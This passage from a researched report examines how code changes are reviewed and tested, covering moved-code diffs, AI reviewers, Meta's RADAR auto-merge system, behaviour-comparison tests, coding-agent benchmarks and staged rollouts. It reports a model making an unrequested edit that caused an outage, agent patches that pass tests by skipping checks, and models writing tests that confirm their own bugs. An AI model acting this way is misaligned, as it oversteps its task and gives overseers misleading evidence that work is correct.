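[moved]    -        save(page)
[moved]    -        if page.is_last:
[moved]    -            break
```

It would classify the added lines like this:

```
[moved]    +        if error:
[moved]    +            # continue with other installations
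[moved]    +            log(error)
[new]      +            continue
[moved]    +        save(page)
[moved]    +        if page.is_last:
[moved]    +            break
```

The `dimmed-zebra` mode dims most of the moved text, so the two altered lines would stand out. Schöler (2021), a software engineer, recommends it for finding small changes in large blocks of moved code.

A simpler mode, `plain`, marks a line as moved if it is deleted in one place and added in another. It would mark the deleted `break` as moved, because the block contains a second, identical `break` that did move. The other modes do not mark matching blocks with fewer than 20 letters and digits, so they would not mark a lone `break`.

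A change in the order of lines is harder to spot because every line still has a match. In the example in *diff.c*, a function checks whether the user is authorised and then does something sensitive, but the moved copy does the sensitive step before the check. The zebra modes show where the order has changed by giving neighbouring blocks alternating colours.

The feature is off by default, so a reviewer has to know that it exists. A reviewer who reads pull requests on a website will see similar colours only if the site offers them. If the moved block is indented differently, its lines no longer match unless the reviewer also adds the option `--color-moved-ws=allow-indentation-change`. Git leaves the deleted `break` and the new `continue` in the usual colours, so the reviewer has to work out that one replaced the other.

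A refactoring-aware diff tool can make that connection. Such tools compare syntax trees, like the software that Horikawa and colleagues used to recognise refactorings. If a tool matches the deleted block with the added one, it can compare the two copies directly:

```
             # continue with other installations
             log(error)
-            break
+            continue
```

The error is now as easy to see as in any other one-line diff. This depends on the tool finding the right match, which is harder if the author also split the block or rewrote much of it. A reviewer without such a tool can get the same result by saving each copy in its own file and running an ordinary diff.

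### Separating moves from edits

When an engineer wants to move a function and also improve it, the work is easier to review if one commit only moves the function and another only changes it. In the first commit, every deleted line should reappear elsewhere, and a short program can check this. In the second, the diff shows each old line next to its replacement.

The rule would have made the model's word change at sketch.dev easier to catch, because any line without a match in a move-only commit is either a mistake or something the author has to explain. It would not have prevented the change, because the model made it without being asked. The check for unmatched lines should be automatic, since a reviewer who trusts the label "move only" has little reason to read the moved block.

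Most moves involve some edits. The new file may need extra imports, and a variable may have a different name there. These lines will fail the check, and if there are many, a reviewer can miss a real mistake among them. Even code that matches perfectly can behave differently, since a `break` can end a different loop in its new position.

### AI reviewers

Another way to cope with long diffs is to have a language model review them. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which people with AI assistance reported more minor problems but no additional serious defects. They suggest the assistance may draw reviewers' attention to easier problems. If so, counting comments would make AI review look more useful than it is.

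Models are more reliable when they can run the code than when they read a patch and judge it in one step. By running code, AI agents found differences in behaviour in 60 of the 88 programs that Hong and colleagues gave them, and requiring a test to reproduce each difference eliminated most false alarms. In the earlier comparison of AI-written patches with correct ones, models judging in one step were right 80% to 87% of the time.

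These figures don't show how often an AI reviewer would catch an outage in normal use. The programs that Hong and colleagues tested probably contained far more faults than ordinary diffs do. At Meta, where about two diffs in a thousand cause an outage, a reviewer that wrongly objected to 13% of harmless diffs would raise about 65 false alarms for every harmful diff.

A model may also miss mistakes that it would make itself. Suppose a model writes 100 faulty patches and the reviewing model normally misses 20% of faults. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the first model's mistakes, 20 faulty patches get through. But if half of the faults come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the reviewer misses all 50 of those and 10 of the others, so 60 get through. The tests by Hong and colleagues showed that models do share some errors, but not how often this happens in review, or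 whether a model from another company would be a much better check.

A company with outage records could measure this by mixing old diffs that caused outages with harmless ones, having several models review them, and counting the faults caught and the false alarms. Repeating the test with faulty patches written by each model would show whether models are worse at finding their own mistakes.

### Highlighting the riskiest hunks

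Meta has tried using a model to direct a human reviewer's attention. Liu and colleagues started with the language model that produces the Diff Risk Score. When it scores a diff, the model gives each piece an attention weight, a number that reflects how much the model draws on that piece. The researchers combined these weights into a score for each line, hunk and file, and highlighted those with the highest scores.

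They tested this on diffs that had caused outages. For each diff, an expert, usually its author, identified the lines responsible, and three other engineers checked the answer.

| Highlighted | Diffs where this included a responsible line | Average share of changed lines to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hunk | 30.76% | 15.37% |
| 2 hunks | 53.85% | 26.28% |
| 3 hunks | 64.38% | 38.15% |
| 30 lines | 53.85% | 22.80% |
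| 3 files | 92.30% | 78.61% |

A reviewer who read only the two highlighted hunks would read about a quarter of the changed lines. In 53.85% of the diffs, those lines would include at least one that was responsible for the fault, though she might not recognise it. In the other 46%, the highlighting would direct her away from the cause.

Liu and colleagues don't compare the method with highlighting random lines. If each diff had one faulty line, a random 26% of the lines would include it 26% of the time, so the method would be about twice as good as chance. The advantage would be smaller if many diffs had several faulty lines. The sample also seems small. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests about 26 diffs, and 14 out of 26 is consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 71%.

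Of 55 responses from early users about the highlighting, 48 were negative. Some complained that it picked out test files, generated code or boilerplate. Attention weights also don't distinguish between code that raised the risk score and code that lowered it, so a highlighted hunk may have made the diff look safer. People with complaints are more likely to respond, but the researchers acknowledge these specific faults.

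### Should a person read every AI-written change?

Engineers who disagree about whether to read AI-written code may still agree that it needs strict checks. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than human code. None of the safeguards he lists, which include tests, daily fuzzing and automated reviews, requires a person to read every line.

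One reason to read every change is to keep understanding the code. Willison summarises a talk which argued that programmers build up "cognitive debt" when they stop following how their agents' code works. They then find it harder to direct the next change, and presumably to repair the code during an outage. Requiring somebody to read and approve each change also means that at least one person can answer for it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, twice the share for human-written ones.

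One argument for selective reading is that reviewers have more code to read. Adams and colleagues report that the average size of human-submitted diffs at Meta roughly doubled in a year, while the number of diffs per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents. The share of diffs reviewed within a day fell. Reviewers who must read everything may read it all quickly, including the few changes that most need attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, among the effects that researchers still need to study.

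The two sides also disagree about how many outages the extra reading would prevent. In Meta's earlier test, the riskiest 10% of diffs caused about 42% of outages and the safest 50% caused about 12%. Suppose 20 of 10,000 diffs would cause an outage and a careful reader catches 30% of the harmful diffs she reads. Reading the riskiest 1,000 would prevent about 2.5 outages. Reading the safest 5,000 would prevent about 0.7, or about one-eighteenth as many per diff read.

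This calculation favours selective reading only if the score ranks AI-written diffs as well as it ranks human ones, which nobody has shown publicly. It also omits the value of what reviewers learn. A company may reasonably want people to read safe changes so that somebody understands the code when it fails.

### Meta's RADAR system

Meta uses selective reading in RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which approves and merges some diffs without human review. It first sorts diffs by source. Some come from codemods, which are programs that make the same kind of edit in many places. Others come from RACER, an AI agent that follows runbooks, which are prepared prompts for particular jobs such as removing unused code. The rest come from people, who may have used AI.

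| Source | Usual risk threshold | AI review of each diff | Human review if the diff passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | none | no | none, because Meta approves the codemod itself |
| Codemod that uses a language model | safest 20% | yes | none |
| RACER runbook on an approved list | safest 50% | yes | none |
| Other RACER runbook | safest 20% | yes | none |
| Person | safest 5% | yes | after merging, or none if the diff passes stricter checks |

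Meta can use a looser threshold for some AI-written diffs because a runbook repeats one narrow job and can be judged by its record. This doesn't mean that Meta considers AI-written code safer. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no incidents, had few diffs reversed or rejected, and merged enough diffs to judge it by. Daily limits range from 10 to 2,000 diffs per runbook. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive code.

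To be eligible for RADAR, people must have a suitable role and belong to a team with an on-call rota. Their diffs must be finished, pass the automated tests, and not change certain files or contain certain phrases. RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to financial reporting rules and anything that needs an additional review, regardless of the diff's source. Parts of Meta can set their own thresholds, and one has relaxed its threshold for AI-written diffs so far that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer alone.

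The AI reviewer sorts each change in a diff into categories. Safe categories include new tests, altered comments, the removal of unused code and refactoring that doesn't change behaviour. Any sign of risk, such as a logic error, a security flaw or a large structural change, sends the diff to a person. The reviewer's confidence must also be at least 8 out of 10. Approved AI-written diffs then wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

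By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720, and it could review 25,000 in a day. Engineers reverted RADAR's diffs at one-third the rate of other diffs, and RADAR's diffs caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. If about two in a thousand other diffs cause incidents, RADAR's rate would mean roughly 21 incidents among all the diffs it reviewed. Experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

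These rates don't show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR handles only diffs that Meta already expects to be safe. In Meta's earlier test, the safest half of diffs caused outages at less than one-seventh the rate of the other half, before any difference in review. RADAR's other rules exclude more of the risky work, which could explain much of the remaining gap. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not causal. A better test would be to send a random sample of RADAR's approved diffs to human reviewers and count the real defects they find.

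Meta also relaxed one risk threshold from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report no sign that this made RADAR less safe, but other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. They found that the median time diffs spent in review was 35% lower with RADAR. They also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a diff. No time can fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that other diffs took several times as long to close.

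A change like the one at sketch.dev would be a difficult case for RADAR. Its author would describe it as a refactoring that preserves the code's behaviour, which is one of the safe categories. If the diff also had a low risk score, only the AI reviewer and the automated tests could stop the altered word from reaching the shared code. Adams and colleagues do not report how often the AI reviewer catches such errors.

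## Experiments with tests that compare behaviour before and after a change

A test of about ten lines can expose the altered loop at sketch.dev. Suppose the simplified loop from the earlier section is in a function named `sync`, which takes the list of installations and the function that fetches pages. The test replaces the real service with a stand-in that always returns an error:

```
calls = []

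def always_fails(installation):
    calls.append(installation)
    return None, "service unavailable"

@time_limit(seconds=2)
def test_moves_on_after_error():
    sync(["A", "B"], always_fails)
    assert calls == ["A", "B"]
```

The old code makes one call for each installation and returns, so the test passes. The new code keeps calling the stand-in for installation A and never returns. Without the time limit, the test would hang instead of failing. A slow machine can exceed the time limit even without an endless loop, so the test is more reliable if the stand-in raises an exception on its third call, which ends the test at once.

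Most tests of such a function would use a service that works. Here is what each version does with one installation that has two pages:

| Stand-in service | Old code (`break`) | New code (`continue`) |
|---|---|---|
| never fails | 2 calls, saves 2 pages | 2 calls, saves 2 pages |
| fails once, then works | 1 call, saves nothing | 3 calls, saves 2 pages |
| always fails | 1 call, then returns | never returns |

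A test suite that covers only successful calls passes on both versions because it never runs the changed line. If the error is temporary, the new code looks like an improvement because it retries and saves both pages. A test with a temporary error would run every line of the function and still pass if it checked only that the function finished.

### Failures in error handling

Error-handling code causes a large share of the worst failures. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. In 48 of them, all or most users lost normal access or lost their data. Incorrect handling of an error that the program had detected and could have survived caused 92% of these catastrophic failures, but was involved in only 25% of the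 others.

Many of the mistakes were simple. In 25% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code did nothing or only logged the error. In 8%, it shut down the whole system for too broad a class of errors. In 2%, a programmer had left a note such as "TODO" in place of the missing code, and one of these unfinished handlers took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In a further 23%, any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed the fault. Yuan and colleagues conclude that simple tests or careful reading could have caught all of these, a total of 58% of the catastrophic failures. With only 48 cases, the true share could be between about 44% and 71%.

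Small tests could also reproduce most of the 198 failures. A unit test, which runs one part of a program by itself, was enough for 77% of them, and 98% needed no more than three machines. But reproducing a known failure is easier than anticipating one. Most of the failures required at least two events, such as starting a service and then writing a file, and the order usually mattered.

The sample behind the 92% leaves out all the errors that programs handled correctly, so the figure can't show how often error handling goes wrong. It also comes from systems of one type, more than a decade ago. It is still some reason to look first at the changed lines in a diff that run only after an error. Such a line deserves its own test, even if the rest of the diff is routine.

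The correct response to an error depends on the situation. In one of the failures, the HBase database lost data because it logged an error and carried on, and its developers fixed this by making HBase retry. But at sketch.dev, an accidental retry caused the outage.

### Compilers and static checkers

Yuan and colleagues built Aspirator, a static checker, which examines code without running it. It searches for the three simplest mistakes in error handlers: ignoring an error, shutting everything down too readily, and containing a note that the handler is unfinished. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, and developers confirmed or fixed 143 of these. Using it earlier and acting on its reports would have prevented over 30% of the catastrophic failures in the study.

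Type systems let a compiler reject code that uses the wrong kind of value, and a strong type system could have prevented Cloudflare's December 2025 outage. Java's compiler also requires programmers to address many kinds of error in their code. In the 2014 study, developers had checked for the error in all but one case, but the code they wrote to handle it was often wrong.

Replacing `break` with `continue` violates no type rule, since both are valid inside a loop. A team could write a rule against retrying without a pause or a limit, which would catch this mistake but also flag some deliberate retries.

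### Planting faults and errors

The stand-in service is a small example of fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault, such as a lost connection or a full disk, to see how a program responds. Some tools inject faults at random while the whole system runs. Suppose a test run makes 10,000 calls to other services, the tool picks one at random to fail, and only one particular call leads to the faulty handler. The tool then needs about 6,900 runs for an even chance of reaching that handler.

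Two of the five systems in the study by Yuan and colleagues are part of Hadoop, whose developers already had a tool for injecting errors. The failures that reached users were therefore probably those the tool had missed. The researchers recommend starting from the error-handling code and working backwards to a test that reaches it. One HBase failure required a server to die just after taking over some data, while another part of the system was still recording the handover. A tool that injects errors at random would rarely produce that sequence, but a test can raise the resulting error directly.

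Mutation testing measures how well tests catch errors by planting errors in the program itself. A tool makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, it has "killed" that mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

Changing `break` to `continue` is a natural mutation. If a team had applied it to the original loop, the mutant would have survived a suite with only successful calls, and the engineers would have learned that no test checked how the loop responds to errors. The method can also expose weak tests in the earlier shipping example, where only a test with a total of exactly 50 would catch a change from `total >= 50` to `total > 50`.

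Some mutants survive because the mutation doesn't change the program's behaviour. No test can kill these, and no tool can always tell whether a mutant behaves the same as the original program, so people have to examine some survivors by hand.

### Meta's catching tests

Most automatically generated tests pass when created and stay in the codebase to detect later mistakes. Meta calls these hardening tests, whereas a catching test is meant to fail on a particular diff.

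In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) define a weak catch as a test that fails on the new version of the code. Meta looks for weak catches that pass on the old version, so that the failure can be traced to the change. A strong catch is a weak catch that fails because the change has a bug. A weak catch that fails even though the change is correct is a false alarm, which they call a strictly weak catch.

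Meta generates catching tests in two ways. The simpler method treats the diff as if it were a mutant and asks a language model for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new code. The other method has several steps:

1. A model infers the purpose of the diff from its code, title and summary.
2. It lists ways in which an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong.
3. For each risk, it creates a mutant of the old code containing that mistake.
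4. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the mutant.
5. Meta runs those tests on the actual diff and keeps any that fail.

For a diff that moves the sketch.dev loop, a model might list the risk that an error at one installation blocks the others. A test for that risk would resemble the one at the start of this section.

| Method | Tests | Weak catches | Share of tests | Share of diffs with a weak catch |
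|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts at hardening tests | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | not given |
| Hardening tests, no extra requirement | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Hardening tests that add coverage | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% | not given |
| Hardening tests that kill mutants | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Diff treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Inferred purpose and risks | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

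Becker and colleagues report that using the diff produces about four times as many weak catches as hardening tests do, but this is true only of hardening tests required to add coverage or kill mutants. Compared with hardening tests that had no such requirement, treating the diff as a mutant was only slightly better, while inferring the diff's purpose roughly tripled the rate of weak catches per test and doubled the share of diffs with a weak catch.

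Nearly all weak catches are false alarms, so Meta uses two filters. One applies fixed rules, such as discarding failures caused by a broken test runner. The other uses several language models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to score how likely it is that the change in behaviour was unintended. On 600 weak catches that engineers had also examined, discarding those with the lowest scores reduced human review work by about 70%. The models were right about more than 98% of the catches they classified as false alarms, but Becker and colleagues point out that a filter that rejected everything would also do well on that measure.

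These rules might discard the loop test. One of them treats a test as a probable false alarm if it expects a function to run a particular number of times, because a harmless rewrite can change that number. A test that checked only whether `sync` returns would be less likely to be discarded. Another of Meta's rules favours the loop test, because it counts any specific change in behaviour as suspicious if the diff is supposed to be a refactoring.

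After filtering and human review, Meta contacted 41 engineers, described the change in behaviour to each, and asked whether it was intended, so that nobody had to read a test first. Eight engineers confirmed a bug, and Meta judged that four of these bugs would have caused severe failures. The other 33 alarms took a few minutes each to dismiss. At five minutes each, that is less than three hours of engineers' time for eight bugs, not counting the time staff spent reviewing the candidates beforehand.

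The 19.5% success rate is based on few cases, and the true rate could be between about 10% and 34%. Meta also directed the tests at diffs that a model had flagged as high-risk, where bugs are more common. The results show that catching tests can stop serious failures, but Becker and colleagues do not report how many bugs in those diffs the tests missed, so the share of failures stopped cannot be calculated from these results.

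### Running the old and new versions side by side

A tool can also call both versions of a function from one program, as in regression verification, but run them on chosen inputs instead of trying to prove a result for every input. Le-Cong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *PatchGuru*, give an example in which a patch should make a function return its input plus 1 but adds 2 by mistake. With the names changed, their program is:

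```
def old_f(x): return x
def new_f(x): return x + 2

for x in [1, 2, 3]:
    assert new_f(x) == old_f(x) + 1
```

The last line states how the new result should relate to the old one, and it fails on the first input.

PatchGuru uses a language model to write programs that compare behaviour before and after a change, based on the pull request's description, discussion and any linked bug report. The programs' assertions cover both behaviour that should change and behaviour that should stay the same. If they all pass, the model adds more general assertions and unusual inputs. If one fails, the model reviews the failure before PatchGuru warns anyone.

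One pull request to Marshmallow, a Python library for converting and checking data, was meant to make it accept addresses of local files, such as `file:///etc/passwd`. It did, but PatchGuru found that the new version still rejected `FILE:///etc/passwd`, with `FILE` in capitals. The old version had rejected it too, so a tool that only looked for differences between the versions would have missed the problem.

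Le-Cong and colleagues ran PatchGuru on 400 pull requests that four popular Python projects had already merged. It produced working comparison programs for 336 of them and issued 39 warnings, of which 24 identified real inconsistencies between the code and its stated purpose. Seven of the 24 were errors in the description, which left out something reasonable that the code did. The other 17 were bugs in the code, 12 of them previously unknown. The projects' developers confirmed all 12 and had fixed 11 by the time of the paper. Reviewers and existing tests had missed all of these bugs before the merge.

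Over half of the 15 false warnings came from inputs that could not occur in normal use. Without the model's review of its own failures, PatchGuru would have issued 195 warnings, about 13% of them correct. On average, each pull request took 9 minutes and cost 7 cents.

The researchers also planted errors in the new versions. PatchGuru's assertions detected 70% of these errors, the projects' own tests detected 58%, and the two together detected 81%. So the tools work better alongside existing tests than in place of them.

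OpenAI's Codex reviewed the 24 pull requests in which PatchGuru had found a problem and identified 12 of the problems. This comparison favours PatchGuru because it includes only pull requests where PatchGuru had succeeded. On 40 other pull requests, Codex issued 23 warnings, of which 2 were correct. Both tools used GPT-5-mini, a small model, so either might do better with a stronger one.

PatchGuru accepts only pull requests that modify a single function, which excludes most moves of code from one file to another. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool that handles changes to as many as three source files. The tool traces which public functions lead to the changed code, prompts a model to write tests that call them, and reports which changed lines the tests have not yet run. It found a difference in behaviour in 78.2% of 463 pull requests.

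Hu and colleagues count two versions as behaving differently if their outputs differ, if only one stops with an error, or if both stop with different types of error. They ignore details such as timestamps, and they rerun each test and discard it if its result varies. An endless loop produces neither an output nor an error, so a tool that follows this definition also has to treat a timeout as an error.

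### Which differences are mistakes

A tool that finds a difference in over three-quarters of pull requests cannot treat each one as a bug, because most changes are supposed to alter something. In the shipping example, the edit that introduced the bug changed the fee for an order of ten items at 20 dollars from 0 to 5 dollars, and the repair changes it back to 0. Comparing the versions before and after either edit finds the same mismatch, so telling which edit is the mistake requires knowing what each was meant to do.

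*Testora* (2025) describes a tool that gives each difference to a language model along with the pull request's title, description and commit messages, and asks whether the difference was intended. When Le-Cong and colleagues ran Testora on their 400 pull requests, 7 of its 22 warnings were correct, but it found 5 problems that PatchGuru had missed.

The description may be incomplete or wrong, as it was in 7 of PatchGuru's 24 findings. An author may also combine a refactoring with a bug fix, in which case a tool cannot treat every difference in behaviour as an error. This is another reason to put moves and edits in separate commits, since a tool can then flag any difference in a move-only commit without inferring the author's intention.

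### AI patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Researchers usually measure coding agents by whether their patches pass a set of tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines three agents' patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for quality. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed in the original fix. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

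They then had a model write tests to distinguish each patch from the developers' fix, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the fix. Many of the differences were acceptable. They examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect.

One of the wrong patches concerned SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In a mode that turns off automatic simplification, SymPy rejected ordinary points with an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The developers corrected the check, but the agent's patch skipped it in that mode. The false error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy would then accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. A test with an invalid point in that mode would have exposed this, just as a test with an invalid signature would have exposed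 Apple's "goto fail" bug.

Stricter tests lower agents' scores. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that strengthening the tests for half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified lowered scores by an average of 14.56 percentage points. In one task, the original tests tried only text passwords, and 25 patches passed even though they failed on other types of value. *Probe to Generate* (2026) used mutants of the developers' fixes to find gaps in benchmark tests, and the added tests lowered the scores of ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%.

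Tests can be too strict, so a lower score does not prove that every newly rejected patch was wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct patches for not following details that the task never mentioned. Others check too little, so incomplete patches pass. Human reviewers found this second problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and AI agents found it in 4.1%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) likewise concludes that a difference from the developers' fix still has to be judged against the original request.

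Passing the tests is also not enough for a project to accept a patch. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI patches without telling them who or what wrote them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this rate, METR found that about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be merged.

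The rejected half includes patches that worked, because some were rejected for poor style rather than for damaging other code or failing to solve the problem. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, unlike most human contributors. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

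A patch can pass the tests an agent runs before submitting it and still be wrong. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs by an agent using Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. In about half of the runs, the agent ran the module or file that held the benchmark's hidden tests and got a pass, but 28% of the patches from those runs failed the hidden tests.

Tests that the model writes itself have a further weakness, because they can repeat its mistake. Suppose a model has written the faulty shipping function, which adds the price to the quantity. If it then reads its own code to work out what the function should return, it may write:

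```
assert shipping_fee(20, 10) == 5
```

The correct fee is 0, but the test passes, and it will fail as soon as somebody repairs the function.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using faulty programs that the models had written for short Python tasks. Tests that a model wrote later in the same conversation as the program detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests it wrote in a new conversation from the task description alone. Asking the model to reason step by step about the code did not remove the gap.

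Both rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues left out easy faults and chose the hardest one available for each task. Coverage did not explain the gap, since the tests ran about 95% to 99% of the lines in both conditions. Tests written from the description were often less likely to include an input on which the program misbehaved, but they detected more faults overall. The researchers suspect this is because the expected answers in those tests were more often correct.

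Other studies also found that models write worse tests when they see faulty code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests detected at most about 30% of faults in model-written code, even when the models received a specification and inputs that triggered the faults.

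For a refactoring, a team can run the old code to get the expected results instead of relying on the model to predict them. The model then only has to choose inputs, which should include failing services and invalid data. For a bug fix, the old code gives the wrong answer on the inputs that matter most, so somebody has to work out the right answer without copying it from the patch.

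## What staged rollout and rollback have caught and missed

In January 2026, Cloudflare released a faulty version of its public DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical addresses behind website names. The company released it in stages, but it reached 90% of its servers before anyone declared an incident. According to Cloudflare's *What came first*, a change meant to save memory also altered the order of the records in some answers. The new version spent four weeks in a testing environment and then almost 18 hours spreading across the network. Rolling it back took another hour and a half.

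The records were still present but in a different order, so a check that counted crashes or unanswered requests could have found nothing wrong. A staged release stops a fault only if the fault appears during the release and changes something engineers measure.

### How the controls work

In a canary release, a company with 1,000 servers might install the new version on 10 of them, wait an hour, and compare their error rate, speed and memory use with those of 10 servers still running the old version. If the two groups look alike, the company installs the new version on 100 servers and then on the rest. With an automatic health check, software makes the comparison and stops or reverses the release if the difference exceeds a set limit.

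A canary release works only if the canary's traffic resembles everyone else's and the canary can't harm the other servers, which it may do if they all share a database. It also protects only against changes that go through the staged process. In the software engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, Gergely gives the example of a 2023 outage that cost the monitoring company Datadog $5 million. Datadog ran its service on three cloud providers, but its machines all installed an operating system update in the same time window.

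In the code, a feature flag might look like this invented example:

```
if flag_is_on("new_quota_check", project):
    new_check(project)
else:
    old_check(project)
```

Engineers can turn on a feature flag for one project at a time, and turning it off again helps as long as the old code still works. A kill switch works only if the rest of the program can run without the feature it turns off. Cloudflare had an outage in December 2025 because its program could not do this.

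A rollback works only if engineers know which release to undo and the old version can read any data the new one has written.

### How long a canary has to run

If each request triggers a defect with independent probability *p*, the chance that *n* requests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the defect at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Here are the results for a defect that affects one request in 100,000, in a service that handles 10,000 requests a second and sends 1% of them to the canary:

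| Requests to the canary | Time needed | Chance of seeing the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | under 2 minutes | about 10% |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | about 63% |
| 300,000 | 50 minutes | about 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | over 99.99% |

If a bug affects a fraction *p* of requests, a canary needs about 3/*p* requests, as a rule of thumb, to have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. For a bug that affects 1 in 100,000 requests, that is 300,000 requests. A small service that receives 10 requests a second would take almost 35 days to send that many to a 1% canary.

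A health check can miss a defect even after the canary has triggered it. Suppose one request in 10,000 fails for unrelated reasons. Among 300,000 requests, engineers would expect about 30 failures without the defect and 33 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the canary would need about 6 million requests, or nearly 18 hours of traffic. But a single failure can be enough to reveal the defect if it produces an error message that nobody has seen before.

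The formula also assumes that requests are independent. If a defect affects every request from one customer in 1,000, and the company chooses 100 customers at random for its canary, the chance of including an affected customer is about 10%. More requests from the same 100 customers would not raise that chance.

A waiting period doesn't help if nothing triggers the defect during the release. *p* is then 0, so the chance of seeing the defect is 0 for any *n*.

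### The controls in four outages

| Outage | Control available | Whether it applied | Why it failed, or what would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| sketch.dev | reverting the change | yes, once engineers had found the loop | a canary could have exposed the loop only after a request failed there |
| Google Cloud | region-by-region release and a "red button" | the staged release covered the program but not the policy data; the button worked | no policy used the faulty code during the release; copying policies region by region would have contained the crash |
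| Cloudflare, December 2025 | gradual release and a killswitch | engineers used the killswitch, but sent the setting to every server at once | the killswitch triggered the defect; a canary would have exposed it |
| Microsoft 365 | gradual release, feature flags and rollback | only while the July update was new | load was too low to trigger the defect, and by November the update was too old to reverse quickly |

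A canary would have helped most at Cloudflare, where the outage affected about 28% of traffic. Twenty requests to a server with the usual mix of customers would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one failure, so a trial of a few minutes on one server would have been enough to reveal the fault.

Cloudflare gradually released the urgent change that morning, the larger memory limit. It switched off the test tool everywhere at once, though that could have waited, so urgency doesn't explain why the second change had no canary.

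Google's case is less clear. In the incident report that Ventrata copied, Google expects that a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, but turning on a flag doesn't create the kind of policy that triggered the fault, one with blank fields. If nobody had made such a policy in staging, the new check could have passed there, as it did in every region, and Google might have turned it on for everyone before the bad policy arrived two weeks later.

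### Cloudflare's reforms

Cloudflare's November 2025 outage began when faulty software generated a bad data file for its bot-detection system (Cloudflare, 2025). After another outage in December, the company began a reform programme named "Code Orange: Fail Small". In spring 2026, it announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages.

Cloudflare's largest change is a system called Snapstone, which releases settings and data files in stages, checks the network's health and reverses the release if it detects a problem. Teams could do this before, but each had to build much of the process itself, so few parts of the network had it consistently. Teams can now set up any file or setting to be released through Snapstone. Cloudflare says its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases".

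Cloudflare also changed its programs to keep using the last good file, where possible, when they receive one they can't read. The company calls this failing stale. If there is no good file, the program either lets traffic through with reduced protection or blocks it, depending on which its engineers have judged less harmful for that service. In May 2026, DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, published faulty security signatures that made millions of domains unreachable. Cloudflare reports that its resolver reduced the effect with a similar approach, serving older stored answers.

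Some systems now run as separate copies for different groups of customers. Each new version of Workers, the system that runs customers' own programs, goes first to the copy for free customers and reaches the most critical copies later and more slowly. This limits the damage from a faulty version, but the first stage would miss a fault in a feature that only paying customers use.

Emergency access was another weakness. Cloudflare's engineers reach their tools through the company's own security products, so an outage could lock them out of the systems they needed to repair. Only a few people could get around this. The company built backup access to 18 important services and practised using it in a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026.

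To stop old habits from returning, Cloudflare wrote a set of engineering rules called the Codex. One rule bans the Rust method `.unwrap()` from most code because it crashes the program when a value is missing. AI reviewers check code against the rules, and a person must also review any code that may violate them.

Cloudflare argues that these rules would have prevented both outages by causing the faulty merge requests to be rejected. This is more convincing for the November outage, in which a Rust program used `.unwrap()`, than for the December one. The faulty Lua line in December was many years old, so a reviewer who saw only new changes would not have seen it. Cloudflare says it applies the rules to its entire codebase, which could solve this if the AI reviewers also search old code and recognise the mistake.

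### Incidents since the reforms began

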